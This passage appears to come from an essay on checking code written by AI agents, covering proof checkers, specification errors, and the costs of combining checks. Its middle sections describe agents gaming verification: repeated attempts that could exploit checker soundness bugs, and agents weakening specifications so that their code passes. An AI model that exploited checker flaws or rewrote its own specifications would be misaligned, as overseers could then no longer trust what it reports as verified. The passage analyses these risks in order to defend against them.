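A proof checker can reduce *f* to zero. The programmer writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do, and the agent writes the code along with whatever hints or proof the checker needs. The checker accepts the code only if it meets the specification for every permitted input. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the shop's delivery rule could be:

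`ensures charge == (if total >= 50 then 0 else 4)`

The verifier would reject the old code, `total > 50`, because it can't prove the statement for a total of exactly 50. Nobody has to think of that case or generate thousands of orders to find it.

If the check never accepts wrong code (*f* = 0), accepted accuracy is *ps*/*ps*, or 100%, however rarely the agent gets the code right. A proof found on the millionth attempt is then as trustworthy as one found on the first, because repeated attempts cannot get wrong code accepted by luck.

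Agents can now find many such proofs. *AxDafny*, by Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), describes a system that revises code and proofs in response to errors the verifier reports. It verified 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes a larger project, in which a developer used about 660 sessions of Claude Code over two months to build lean-zip, a file-compression library in the proof language Lean. The library's main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data below a size limit returns exactly the original.

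The guarantee also depends on the checker being sound. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a bug in its kernel, the core program that checks proofs. The bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement, including a false one. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another flaw, since patched, that made Lean show a bogus proof as correct.

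An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger such a bug, but an agent that makes thousands of attempts to get a proof accepted might find one. A second, separately written checker helps. One such checker, nanoda, didn't have the kernel bug, but the person who discovered that bug then showed that a single proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in nanoda. Checks may fail together when a person or an agent loop searches for something that passes both, even if they fail independently on ordinary errors.

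### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that the code matches the specification, but the specification may not describe what anyone wanted. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least zero. The verifier therefore accepts a program that always returns 0, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

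The specification can also be almost empty. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method of generating verified programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its solutions to HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` clause. For those programs, the verifier had confirmed things such as that the program would finish, but not that its answers were right in general. The original method worked this way, so the mistake is to read "verified" as "correct".

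The researchers' own system requires every component to have a specification, and what is proved about the component must refer to that specification. On two sets of programming problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some of those failures may come from the translation into another language or from the tests themselves, but an incomplete specification would also allow a verified program to fail.

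*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested specifications that agents wrote for 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. It ran each specification on examples of valid and invalid inputs and of right and wrong answers. Some examples came from contestants who had looked for inputs that would break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every example for 77.8% of the problems.

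One illustration asks for the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the number 20 first appears at position 1, counting from zero. The researchers show four ways to get the specification wrong:

- It requires every number to be larger than the one before, so it excludes this valid list.
- It checks the length of the list but not whether the list is sorted, so it allows invalid input.
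- It has no way to report that a number is missing, so it rejects a correct answer.
- It accepts any position that contains 20, so a program that returns 3 can pass.

The last error would allow a wrong program to pass, however rigorous the proof. An AI judge that only read the specifications missed 26% of the failures that were found by running them.

Repeated attempts become dangerous again if the agent is allowed to rewrite the specification as well as the code. A weak specification is easier to satisfy than a strong one, so a loop that keeps any version that passes verification will tend to keep weak specifications. A person should approve the specification before the search begins, and the agent should have no permission to change it. For the delivery rule, that means reading one line, but a large program's specification may be so long that the person misses mistakes in it.

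A proof guarantees only the properties it states, and only for the code it covers. *who watches the watchers* reports an attack that ran more than 105 million generated inputs against a version of lean-zip. The author found no memory faults in the proved code, but did find one in the software that runs Lean programs. An unverified part of the library had another fault, which could make the program unusable. The main theorem also doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is smaller. Taken alone, it would hold for a program that left the data unchanged.

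### Choosing and combining checks

The methods find different errors and have very different costs.

| Method | Main cost | Errors it is good at finding | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Writing tests and keeping them from the agent | Code fitted to the visible tests | Cases nobody thought of |
| Mutation testing | One run of the suite per planted fault | Gaps in the tests | Missing features, misread requests |
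| Property-based tests | Writing a rule and a generator | Unusual inputs that break the rule | Behaviour that no rule covers |
| AI review | From under a cent to about $3 per review | Faults visible in the changed lines | Faults that need wider knowledge of the project |
| Disagreement | Several extra attempts | Errors that vary between attempts | Errors that all attempts share |
| Proof checker | A precise specification, and many failed attempts | Any departure from the specification | Errors in the specification or in unproved parts |

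Running the cheaper checks first saves money. Of 1,000 attempts at the hard task, about 60 pass the tests. Having Opus review all 1,000 at 12 cents each would cost $120, while reviewing only the 60 costs about $7 and leads to the same accepted changes.

The best second check depends on which errors get past the first. For calculations with money, a property-based test takes little effort and catches mistakes at unusual prices. A proof may be worth the effort for a small component that many others rely on, such as a compression library. Neither helps much when a request is ambiguous. In that case, making a few independent attempts or talking with whoever made the request will reveal more.

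A team can measure how much a new check adds by running it on wrong changes that the existing tests accepted, and on correct changes for comparison. Yang and colleagues recommend collecting these changes from a project's own history, by tracing each bug back to the change that introduced it. If a new check accepts 25 of 50 such wrong changes, its true acceptance rate for wrong changes is probably between 37% and 63%. Even if it accepts every correct change, the ratio of its acceptance rate for correct changes to its rate for wrong ones is only about 2. Reaching 90% accepted accuracy on the hard task would take a combined ratio of about 45 on top of the tests, or between five and six independent checks of that strength.
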